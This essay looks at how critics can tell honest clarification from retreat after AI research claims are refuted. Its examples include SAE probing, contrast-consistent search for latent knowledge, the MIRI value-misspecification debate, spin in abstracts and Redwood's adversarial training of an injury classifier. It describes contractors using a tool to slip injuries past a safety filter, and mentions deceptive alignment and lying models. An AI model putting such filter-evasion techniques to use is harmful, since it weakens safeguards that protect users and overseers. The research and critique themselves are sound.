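Marks did say that a fair test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something close to this on three tasks, with a language model in place of a person. They asked the model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the out-of-distribution score on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. The team judged these gains modest next to the loss caused by the unfamiliar data. The result gives Marks's position only slight support, though three tasks are too few to settle the question.

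Marks conceded that many others had held a larger hope, "enumerative safety", which would require an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. Those people "probably do have a big update to make", Marks wrote. This is consistent with the earlier objection, because a person can think sparse probing is a bad test of completeness and still doubt that completeness is achievable, given missing features, messy features and poor reconstruction. Nanda also said the probing result was only one of several reasons for a change of mind.

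With both arguments in hand, a critic can mark the parts:

| Part of the wide claim | What it predicts | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | SAEs reveal things nobody was looking for | They exposed flaws in several datasets, though simpler methods could find similar ones | Not refuted |
| Crispness | A single feature tracks its concept in new settings | The "living room" feature failed in French, and no single feature matched the dense probe on harmful intent | In doubt: the model may not have these concepts |
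| Completeness | Nothing is lost when a probe uses the rebuilt activations | The probe did worse by 0.039 to 0.048 out of distribution | Failed for the SAEs tested |
| Usefulness | SAEs improve on simpler tools in practical tasks | No consistent gain in probing, and far behind prompting in steering | Failed on these tasks, open on others |

The evidence in the discovery row comes from side results. Smith and colleagues noticed a feature that responded to question marks and realized that only their harmless examples contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often didn't match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences and rejected a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe could also pick out the mislabelled sentences, but the team first got the idea from the SAE. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE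 Probing*, they add that existing SAE tools made the work considerably easier.

So a researcher who had only ever claimed discovery could truthfully answer that the three studies don't refute that claim. Peng and colleagues make this argument, pointing out that the negative results all concern concepts someone had specified in advance. A critic can't call that answer a retreat based on its content, but can check the claim record to see whether the researcher had also promised completeness.

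### How this step goes wrong

A critic can refute a claim that nobody made. For example, SAE probes don't help when data are clean and plentiful, but the researchers hadn't claimed they would. Smith and colleagues wrote that it wouldn't be surprising for linear probes to do better on familiar data, since they learn from labels and SAEs don't, and Kantamneni and colleagues called their own version of the result unsurprising. The result from the hard conditions is better to quote, because the researchers had expected SAEs to have an edge there.

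Matching every refuted part to an entry in the claim record avoids this mistake. Completeness is easy to match because, well before these tests, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tied the hope of ruling out harmful behaviour to being able to list all of a model's features.

The claim that SAEs make better classifiers comes from a narrower result. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset about the misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage in general, and they suspected that the Anthropic team had used a weak baseline. For the ordinary probes, the team had taken the maximum of each activation number across the text, which works badly because single numbers rarely mean anything on their own. But Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have the original dataset, so they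 refuted only the claim that the advantage is common, and the result on that dataset may still be correct.

Defenders can misdescribe a test as well. In a write-up on detecting personal information, the interpretability company Goodfire objected that recent evaluations might underrate SAEs because they had mostly used well-labelled data with little change between training and testing. It cited the DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. But the DeepMind experiment was designed to test performance on unfamiliar data, and Kantamneni and colleagues had deliberately corrupted their labels. The objection describes the rest of Kantamneni and colleagues' work more accurately, since only eight of their tasks involved a change in the test data.

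The opposite mistake is to split a claim so finely that nothing can count against it. A defender can always say that a failure concerned only that SAE, at that layer, with that training data. Each of these objections may be reasonable, and researchers have checked some of them. Smith and colleagues retrained their SAEs on chat data because they worried that the originals were unsuitable. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The objection about layers is still open. A commenter on Kantamneni and colleagues' forum post pointed out that using one layer for every task could hurt SAEs more than other methods. The reply was that this was a fair point but probably didn't make a big difference.

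If every failure counts only against the exact combination tested, though, no number of failures can count against the claim that SAEs work. People were interested in SAEs because of what they might do across many concepts and models, and a broad sample of tasks is the right way to test that. Failure on nearly all of 113 tasks is strong evidence against "SAE probes usually help" but only weak evidence against "SAE probes sometimes help", so the critic should check which claim the researchers made.

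The hardest version of this defence to answer is that the SAE found the model's own concept, while the researchers were testing for a human one. A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that a feature might track "schmarmful intent", a concept that matches harmful intent in almost all cases. Such a feature would fail on the unfamiliar examples and still be what interpretability researchers want to know about, but the same defence could be made for every failed classifier.

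The commenter, to their credit, proposed a test. Researchers could use the probes to predict what the model will do, for instance whether it will refuse after reading part of a request. The right answers would then come from the model's behaviour rather than human labels. If SAE features predicted refusals better than a linear probe did, the defence would gain support. If the features did worse there too, their defenders could no longer blame the human definition of harm.

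## Was the narrow claim in print before the refutation?

Suppose an experiment refutes a team's wide claim but not a narrower one, and the team replies that it only ever claimed the narrower one. That claim could still be new, so the critic should check whether the team wrote it down before the result came out. If the team did, hindsight can't have produced the claim. Sam Marks offered evidence of this kind by citing an earlier post about sparse autoencoders.

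To run the test, the critic takes the defender's current wording of the narrow claim and searches the claim record for the earliest entry that a fair reader would take to mean the same thing. The grade depends on where that entry appeared.

| Where the narrow claim was before the refutation | What that shows |
|---|---|
| In the title, abstract or opening | The narrowing is an honest clarification, and readers who expected more misread the text |
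| In the text, but where few readers would see it | The authors knew the limit and did little to pass it on |
| Nowhere, though a general hedge is consistent with it | Almost nothing |
| Nowhere at all | The claim is new, and the authors should say so |
| Only in somebody else's text | People could have known the limit, but the authors get no credit for stating it |

The third grade is the hardest to judge. Researchers write "preliminary" or "a first step" whether or not their papers later hold up, so these words are little evidence that they foresaw a particular failure. A hedge deserves credit if a reader could have used it to predict what went wrong. "We have not tried the lie detector on sales pitches" meets this standard if the detector later fails on sales pitches, but "much work remains" is too general to predict any particular failure.

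### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) suits this test because its inventors and critics all left texts with known dates. The method is meant to find out what a language model knows without relying on what it writes. Models can repeat common misconceptions, and those trained on human ratings of their answers may learn to produce falsehoods that the raters don't catch. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed reading the answer to a yes-or-no question from the model's activations instead, without giving the method any correct answers to learn from.

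They write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the activations for both versions. They then subtract the average "Yes" activations from one and the average "No" activations from the other, so that a probe can't succeed merely by noticing the last word. A linear probe turns the results into two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $p^+$, is the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and $p^-$ is the probability that the "No" version is true. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all the questions:

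$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term rewards consistency. If the probe gives "cats are mammals" a probability of 0.9, it should give "cats are not mammals" a probability of 0.1, so that the two add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by giving every statement 0.5. The second term penalizes that by rewarding confidence. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and zero only when one of them is zero. A probe with a loss near zero must therefore give one version a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

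The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". A probe that gets every answer wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe on the test data twice, with its answers as given and with them reversed, and kept the higher score.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* argues that the CCS loss should find truth because truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". This is the wide claim for CCS, and the phrase "latent knowledge" in the paper's title depends on it.

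"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers got 83.7%. When a series of wrongly answered questions was placed before the real one, most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

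In the abstract, Burns and colleagues say their method stays accurate even when a model is prompted to answer incorrectly. They add in a footnote that a prompt containing correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the misleading prompt may have worsened the models' answers because it was unfamiliar rather than because it was misleading. That caveat gets the second grade because they plainly knew about it but few readers will have seen it.

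### The proof and the bananas

A year later, a team mostly from Google DeepMind showed that the loss has no particular connection to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, start with any yes-or-no feature of the question. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with $p^+=h(q)$ and $p^-=1-h(q)$. Then

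$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2=\big(h(q)-h(q)\big)^2=0$$

$$\min(p^+,p^-)^2=\min\big(h(q),\,1-h(q)\big)^2=0$$

The second line holds because either $h(q)$ or $1-h(q)$ is always zero. This probe is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, but its output depends only on whether the number of letters is even.

The proof shows that such a probe exists but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, not that a linear probe can represent it or that training would find it. The result of training depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and finding that out takes experiments.

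In the first experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes had instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

A more realistic version replaced the stray words with a character's opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. They may not have found the model's idea of what Alice believes, because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end. With a model finetuned to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's view several times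 to get a similarly clear effect.

In the third experiment, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but she expressed no view on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies while doing well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answer.

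Probes trained on the correct answers worked well in all these experiments, so the information was still in the activations, but nothing in CCS favored it. With ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods scored about as well as Burns and colleagues had reported. The experiments therefore refute their explanation for the accuracy figures, but not the figures themselves.

The explanation was already in some doubt. Burns and colleagues had tried a method with no consistency term, which looks for the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. It averaged 70.1%, barely below CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside models. In May 2023 Scott Emmons concluded instead that CCS's performance came mostly from the paired questions and little from the loss.

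### What Burns had already written

Someone defending CCS after the proof could fall back on several narrow claims. Some are in the 2022 paper, and others are in Burns's companion post for alignment researchers, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), which was published the same month and lists things the paper does not show.

| Narrow claim | In the paper | In the companion post |
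|---|---|---|
| CCS can often answer ordinary questions without labels | Abstract | Main finding |
| Nobody has tested it on models that lie | Limitations section | In the list |
| It may find what a human would say instead of what the model believes | Absent | In the list and discussed at length |
| It may find something unrelated to truth | Absent | Absent |
| It was only a beginning | General hedge ("initial step") | General hedge ("prototype") |

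In the third claim, Burns wrote that the paper did not show that anyone could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, "in either current or future language models". Later in the post, Burns expected this to be a problem by default in a future model, but one that researchers could solve with additional constraints. A reader of the post would not have been very surprised that CCS could pick up Alice's opinion.

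Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a position Burns already held, citing the December 2022 post for the hope that a model will contain only a few "truth-like" features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the right one. They disagree, arguing that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Neither side had much evidence about how many such features there are, but Burns clearly hadn't invented the hope to escape the proof.

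The statement "CCS was never supposed to tell beliefs apart from human opinion by itself" would be an honest clarification for readers of the post, but not for someone who had read only the paper. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong made the same distinction in January 2024, calling the companion post "substantially more nuanced" and noting that the paper doesn't discuss the problem. The reviewer thought the paper's results were somewhat overstated and wished more academics would write posts like it.

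But the post doesn't cover the banana case. Burns described CCS as a way to find candidate "truth-like" features, and whether a prompt ends in "Banana" is not truth-like. The nearest thing to a warning is in the paper's description of the method, where Burns and colleagues write that the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question differ in two salient ways, the last word and the truth, and that they remove the first to find the second. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, who tried to repair CCS in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), describe this as an implicit assumption that the next most salient feature is the knowledge researchers want. A very alert reader could have asked what happens if that feature is something else. Burns and colleagues considered whether a probe might be exploiting a quirk of one dataset, but dismissed the idea because probes trained on one dataset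 usually worked on the others.

Other people raised the possibility before the proof. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann had found by July 2023 that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and had argued that consistency alone can't identify truth. This evidence belongs to the fifth grade. A defender could use it to argue that specialists knew about the problem by late 2023, but not that Burns and colleagues had warned them.

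### Roger's experiments and Burns's reply

Burns's reply to an even earlier text allows a second test. Nine months before the proof, Fabien Roger (2023) checked the claims for CCS one at a time in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger felt that people had got "a bit carried away" with the original results.

Roger found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. They can't score below 50%, because the scoring method reverses all the answers whenever most of them are wrong. Roger then trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. At least twenty probes reached similar accuracy on most datasets. On UnifiedQA, ruling out the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%.

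These results affect whether it is practical to list a few candidates and pick one. Burns had guessed that choosing among them would take one to three bits of information, and thought that even ten would be manageable. Roger estimated that it would take twenty or more bits, because combinations of good directions are often good too.

In a comment under Roger's post, Burns replied that "we definitely weren't claiming to find a uniquely good direction". The record supports this, although the comment alone looks like a typical retreat. In the companion post, Burns had warned that CCS might find a different truth-like feature from the one researchers wanted. The paper is less clear. In one heading, Burns and colleagues state that CCS finds "a task-agnostic representation of truth", but they don't claim in the paper that no other direction would do as well.

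Burns also kept defending the riskier claim that truth-like features are few. All twenty probes might sort the same statements into true and false, just as many different lines can separate two distant clusters of points. If so, they would be one feature for practical purposes. Researchers could test this by checking how often the probes disagree on new questions. Someone retreating from a claim would be unlikely to volunteer a prediction that could fail.

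### After the refutation

Burns commented on drafts of the proof, and there is no sign that Burns or the other three inventors of CCS answered it by saying they had meant less. The nearest thing to a response is in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which Burns and Roger co-wrote. In it, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) agree with Farquhar and colleagues that CCS "often cannot find knowledge", because many other prominent features satisfy the same logical properties. In 2022, Burns and colleagues had expected few features to do so. The 2025 passage comes close to an acknowledged correction, since it reverses the wide claim and gives the correct reason, but it is in an appendix and doesn't mention that Burns had once argued the opposite.

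The LessWrong reviewer defended CCS on different grounds. Whatever became of the method, the reviewer thought, the paper had introduced a wide audience to the idea of finding knowledge without labels and had shown that simple techniques could make progress. This passes the test easily, because Burns and colleagues ended their paper by calling unsupervised methods a "tractable and underexplored research direction", and Burns described this as one of the main contributions in the companion post. Roger's random probes weaken this defence somewhat, because part of the surprise in 2022 was that anyone could beat chance without labels.

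Researchers now call this line of work unsupervised elicitation. Wen and colleagues have a language model label a dataset by itself. Their method searches for labels that don't contradict one another, where the model can predict each label from the others. They then finetune the model on those labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this gave 90.9% accuracy, against 92.0% for finetuning on the correct labels. For judging solutions to school maths problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%.

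Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make their method fail. They decided that the better of two poems would always be the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. The method did no better than guessing. They report the failure under its own section heading and conclude that their method can't elicit a concept unless it is "salient" to the model. This is a far better hedge than "initial step", because it states a specific condition and is backed by an experiment.

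It still doesn't cover every later failure. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), again including Roger, tested CCS and several newer techniques on more realistic data. When the prompt for a maths problem included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Most lost less than five with extra punctuation, and less than two with a change of tense. When the prompt asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The exceptions combined many probes, and they didn't succeed reliably on other data.

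In the poem task, the model had no way to guess the concept. In these tests, it could recognize correct answers, but something else was more prominent. Wen and colleagues had written that their method "addresses this challenge", so a defender who cited the sun poems in reply to the 2026 results would deserve only partial credit. However, Canavan and colleagues didn't run that exact method, so their evidence against it is indirect. They used a related method that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. It did badly on the political statements but avoided the distraction on one set of online comments.

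They also combined maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, hoping that the methods would be less confident about the opinions. None of the methods did this well. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, the same team reports that one technique marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Errors like this are easy to catch in a test with known answers, but they could go unnoticed where nobody has the answers, which is where people will most want to use these methods.

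The 2022 paper still has uses that the refutation doesn't affect. In August 2026, for example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cited it as work that recovers "latent truth-related information" without supervision. That wording is weaker than "knowledge" and is accurate for ordinary prompts.

### When both sides quote the same old texts

Nobody disputes what Burns's post means, but the test is harder to apply when people disagree about what the old texts mean. This happened in an argument about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long maintained that aligning advanced AI would be extremely difficult. The awkward result in this case was that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and gives sensible answers to ethical questions, which led some people to ask whether MIRI should now be more optimistic.

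In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) paraphrases MIRI's answer as saying that the argument was never about getting an AI to understand human values, only about getting it to care about them. Barnett agrees that MIRI expected advanced AI to understand human values. But he says there was a third problem between understanding and caring, which was to give people a usable function that scores outcomes roughly as a human would. He says MIRI had expected this to be hard too, and that GPT-4 had made it look much easier.

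Barnett has good quotations to support his argument. In 2016 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he retold the story of Mickey Mouse's magic broom, which floods a room because its only instruction is to fill a cauldron, and called it "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. He also said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a process for an AI to learn values and making sure that it acts on them.

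MIRI's reading also has support, much of it in passages that Barnett quotes. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, published years before GPT-4, makes the narrow claim that it isn't enough for a system to be smart enough to work out the intended goals, because its designers must also build it to pursue them. Soares has written that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer, had expected AI to handle language so well so early.

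The agenda therefore earns a high grade for the claim that making an AI care is hard. But MIRI's defenders need the claim that making an AI care was the *only* hard part, and finding the first claim in an old text doesn't establish the second. The agenda also supports Barnett less than its phrase "implausible if not impossible" suggests. The phrase describes writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form. MIRI proposed instead that the AI learn values from data, much as programs learn to recognize cats, and GPT-4 learned them in roughly that way. So the agenda is poor evidence that MIRI thought learned values were out of reach, though Soares's "no easy task" is better.

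The two sides also disagree about how good the scoring function had to be. One old definition from MIRI's circle requires a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns our true values "in all its glory". GPT-4's common sense about cauldrons falls far short of that. Barnett replies with Yudkowsky's parable, in which someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wish leaves out judgements that any ordinary person would make, and GPT-4 makes them too. Because the definition supports MIRI and the parable supports Barnett, a critic could make either side look dishonest by quoting only one of them.

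The remaining question is mostly one of emphasis, and no single quotation can settle whether MIRI's writers put 50% or 99% of the difficulty in making an AI care. Someone would have to read the texts one by one and treat the three researchers separately, since each may have believed something different. They would also need the original wording. According to one reviewer of Barnett's post, Yudkowsky has since added a disclaimer about how to read the parable, which readers before GPT-4 didn't have.

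Barnett also had to clarify a claim, because many readers thought the post accused MIRI of believing that AI wouldn't understand human values. Barnett added a notice at the top to deny this. The body of the post supports the denial, since Barnett's response there begins by agreeing that MIRI never saw mere understanding as the problem. A year later, Barnett admitted having been "too careless with my language" and offered a clearer version of the argument, warning that it was "not identical to the content of this post".

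## Do the abstract and the body of the paper agree?

A caveat published before a refutation can still reach almost nobody. Burns and colleagues, for example, put their doubt about the misleading prompt in a footnote and the stronger claim in the abstract. Defenders can often point to such a caveat. To decide how much weight to give it, a critic has to compare the claims at the front of the paper with its findings.

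### How to make the comparison

1. List every claim in the title, the abstract and the announcement. Split any sentence that makes more than one.
2. Find the table, figure or paragraph that supports each claim. If there is none, mark the claim as a hope.
3. Compare the claim with its evidence on scope, size of effect and certainty.
4. Read the rest of the paper for limits and disappointing results, and note which of them are missing from the front.

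The size of an effect is easy to overlook because an abstract can be accurate without giving any numbers. The word "significantly" often misleads readers about size. Most people take it to mean "a lot", but statisticians use it for a difference that chance alone would rarely produce, which may still be tiny.

When critics complain about an abstract, defenders often answer that the body of the paper stated the limitation from the start. This shows that the limitation wasn't hidden, but it is a weak defence of the impression the paper made, because most people who come across a paper see only the title and abstract.

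Abstracts are too short to include every limit, but a limit that would change how readers understand the main claim deserves space more than another sentence about why the topic matters. Anthropic's team eventually included two such limits in the late abstract of "Scaling Monosemanticity".

### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer than anyone in AI. They call it *spin*, which is reporting that makes results look better than the data in the same paper support. A clinical trial normally has a primary outcome, the measure its designers chose in advance as the main test. If the treatment does no better on that measure than chance could explain, the trial has failed to show that it works. The authors may still be tempted to write about other results instead.

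*Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 such trials published in December 2006. It counted wording that suggested a benefit despite the nonsignificant result, or that drew attention away from that result, whatever the motive.

| Part of the article | Articles with spin |
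|---|---|
| Title | 18% |
| Abstract: results | 38% |
| Abstract: conclusions | 58% |
| Main text: results | 29% |
| Main text: discussion | 43% |
| Main text: conclusions | 50% |

Spin was more common in the abstracts than in the matching parts of the main text. But half the articles also had spin in the main text's conclusions, so a critic can't assume the body is accurate and has to check both the abstract and the body against the tables.

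A later experiment, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), tested whether spin affects readers. Boutron, Altman and colleagues rewrote 30 abstracts to remove the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original or a rewritten abstract and rate the treatment's likely benefit from 0 to 10. Clinicians who read the originals gave ratings 0.71 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong and still thought more highly of the treatment.

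The effect is modest, and the interval nearly reaches zero. Alignment researchers may also be better or worse than cancer doctors at recognizing spin in an abstract. Still, the experiment shows that expert readers don't reliably correct for it.

Many people now get their first account of a paper from a language model. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models abstracts with and without spin and found that spin influenced all of them more than it influenced human readers. It also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries. The models could generally detect spin when prompted to, though, and suitable instructions reduced its effect on their answers.

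Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that models can add exaggeration of their own. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. In a comparison with human-written summaries, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to generalize too broadly. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may exaggerate less. Even so, anyone using a model for this test would do better to ask it for each claim and its supporting table than for a summary.

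### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran into this problem in 2022 and corrected it in public. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to filter the output of a language model that wrote fan fiction. The model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, which the classifier had to reject if somebody got hurt in it. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a powerful AI system must not cause even once.

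Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training it on them. Contractors wrote 1,492 story snippets meant to slip an injury past the classifier, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them into 12,514 more. The contractors then produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements to lower it.

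In the announcement, Redwood wrote that adversarial training had improved robustness to the attacks. It also described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. The table below compares the main claims with the evidence in the first version of the paper.

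| Claim | Where | Evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter cuts unsafe sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003% | Abstract | Two missed injuries in a test set with 2,447 | Agrees, but this is the classifier before adversarial training |
| Adversarial training "significantly increased robustness" to the attacks used in training | Abstract | Each successful attack with the tool took 26 minutes instead of 13 | Scope agrees; size missing |
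| It did so without affecting performance on ordinary stories | Abstract | Two missed injuries before, two after | Agrees, but the test could not have detected a modest change |
| The tool made attackers ten times as productive | List of contributions | One contractor | Called "informal", but very uncertain |
| The work is progress against deceptive alignment | Announcement | No experiment on a deceptive system | A hope |

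The problem was what these claims suggested when read together. None of them is false, and Ziegler and colleagues gave most of the evidence openly. They reported in the introduction that adversarial training had halved the rate at which contractors could produce failures, and they also gave the increase from 13 to 26 minutes in the announcement.

The most impressive number in the abstract, the roughly 800-fold drop in unsafe sentences, came entirely from setting the classifier to reject anything remotely suspicious, not from adversarial training. That setting also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, which did little damage because the story model could propose another sentence. This is a real finding about cautious filters, but the paper's title is about adversarial training.

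Adversarial training itself lowered the estimated failure rate from 0.003% to 0.002%, but the confidence intervals (0 to 0.007% and 0 to 0.0056%) overlapped almost completely. The classifier missed the same number of injuries before and after, because it had learned to catch one that it used to miss and had started to miss another. The estimate fell only because the researchers gave more weight to stories for which the filter rejected most proposed sentences, and those weights had changed.

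This confused at least one reader of the announcement. When a commenter said that the effort needed for an attack had only doubled, the reader asked whether the improvement wasn't about a thousandfold. After someone pointed to the two attack times, given in minutes, the reader concluded that a huge gain on ordinary stories had brought only a small gain against attacks. Another commenter explained that the large number came from filtering.

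The tool's speed advantage fell from about tenfold to about 1.5 to 1.7 times in a larger test. In the original experiment, one contractor found an adversarial example every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it. In the NeurIPS version, Ziegler and colleagues reported that contractors took 13 minutes with the tool and 20 without it to fool the original classifier, and 26 and 44 minutes to fool the final one.

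In the announcement, Redwood had also called the tool about a thousand times cheaper than finding failures by chance. Labeling enough random stories to find one failure would cost about $10,000, compared with $8 for an attack using the tool. A reader objected that random sampling was a weak baseline, since people who are trying to fool a classifier will beat it even without a tool. One of the researchers agreed and pointed to the new experiment.

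### The objection and the correction

The most important objection came from a reader who had hoped the project would make failures many orders of magnitude harder to find. The reader wrote that a doubling was close to no change by that standard. Several successive doublings might amount to a meaningful improvement, but the first is probably the easiest to achieve. The reader was also surprised that the announcement and the paper contained little about the difficulty of an attack, which had seemed the main thing to measure.

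A member of the team replied that the post should have answered the question more fully and conceded that the team had hoped for more, but offered three defences. First, the classifier was quite robust by the standards of machine learning. Finding a clear failure without tools would probably take at least several hours, though nobody had tried. Second, the project had made more progress on attack than on defence, because the tool sped up attackers about tenfold. Third, the classifier was small, and bigger models should learn more from the same examples.

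The defence about attack tools relied on the one contractor, so the new figures made it much weaker. The guess about several hours is harder to judge. One of the researchers later took about 40 minutes to build a blatant failure, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, well below the level at which it would reject a sentence. But the researcher used the tool, so this doesn't refute a guess about people working without it.

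The team criticized its results more openly over the next few months. In August, Filan asked Ziegler how good the results were in a podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Ziegler called them "a little bit disappointing compared to what we originally hoped for" and added that adversarial training had not improved reliability on ordinary stories at all, the same finding that the abstract had presented as an absence of harm.

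In September 2022, the team published a follow-up on the forum where it had announced the project. The team explained that it had aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had neither lowered the random failure rate nor removed the most blatant failures. The team wrote that the announcement's tone had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished.

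The team also added a header to the announcement, calling its tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" and linking to the follow-up. Further down, it marked a passage of theoretical argument that it no longer fully stood by. It left the old wording in place so readers can see what was corrected.

A header also stays with the text when it is copied. BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training [Redwood Research Report]*, an audio version for people taking courses, begins with the correction. If Redwood had published only the follow-up, those listeners would probably have heard the original claims without the correction.

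Ziegler and colleagues also changed the abstract for the conference version. They dropped the word "significantly" and gave the doubling in minutes, with and without the tool. They removed the drop from 2.4% to 0.003%, which readers could easily have credited to the wrong cause. In the introduction, they added that adversarial training "did not eliminate failures completely". Someone who reads only the new abstract can see the size of the effect and judge whether a doubling is impressive.

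The conference version still has one gap. In the introduction, Ziegler and colleagues write that the failures left after adversarial training were less severe. They base this on the ratings of one researcher, who scored ten snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each snippet had fooled. They don't mention until the discussion that they could build more severe failures themselves when they used the tool. On the NeurIPS checklist, they answered "Yes" when asked whether their claims match the paper. That answer is reasonable for this version, but authors fill in the checklist about their own work, so it can't replace comparing the claims with the body of the paper.

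This was an acknowledged correction, and a good one. The team corrected the overall impression its first abstract gave, even though nobody had caught the team in a false statement. It could have defended every sentence, including the scope, because the abstract claimed robustness only to "the adversarial attacks that we trained on".

### What the correction left standing

In the follow-up, the team wrote that it had not demonstrated a negative result either, because its own mistakes might explain the weak performance. It still considered adversarial training one of the most promising routes to AI systems that never fail catastrophically.

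The team gave specific reasons for this, though a suspicious reader could call it a retreat to a claim that the experiment can't refute. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died earlier, so the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors repeat the same tricks. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples. At an ordinary threshold, it still classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-made snippets as harmless, although most such snippets contained an injury.

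The team also concluded, contrary to its earlier hopes, that researchers shouldn't expect to achieve robustness easily in hard settings while making many mistakes. It even suspected that much of the measured doubling came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of these particular attacks, without becoming more robust to anything else.

But if the experiment was too poorly executed to count much against adversarial training, it can't count much in its favour either. The same flaws would then weaken both the negative result and the announcement's claim of progress against deceptive alignment. The team could fairly keep its prior reason for thinking the approach promising, which the project had barely tested. That was roughly its position when it moved to simpler tasks, on which it could check failures automatically and learn faster.

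### "The Hot Mess of AI"

A dispute in early 2026 was partly about the same kind of gap and partly about the meaning of a word. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and two of the five authors work there.

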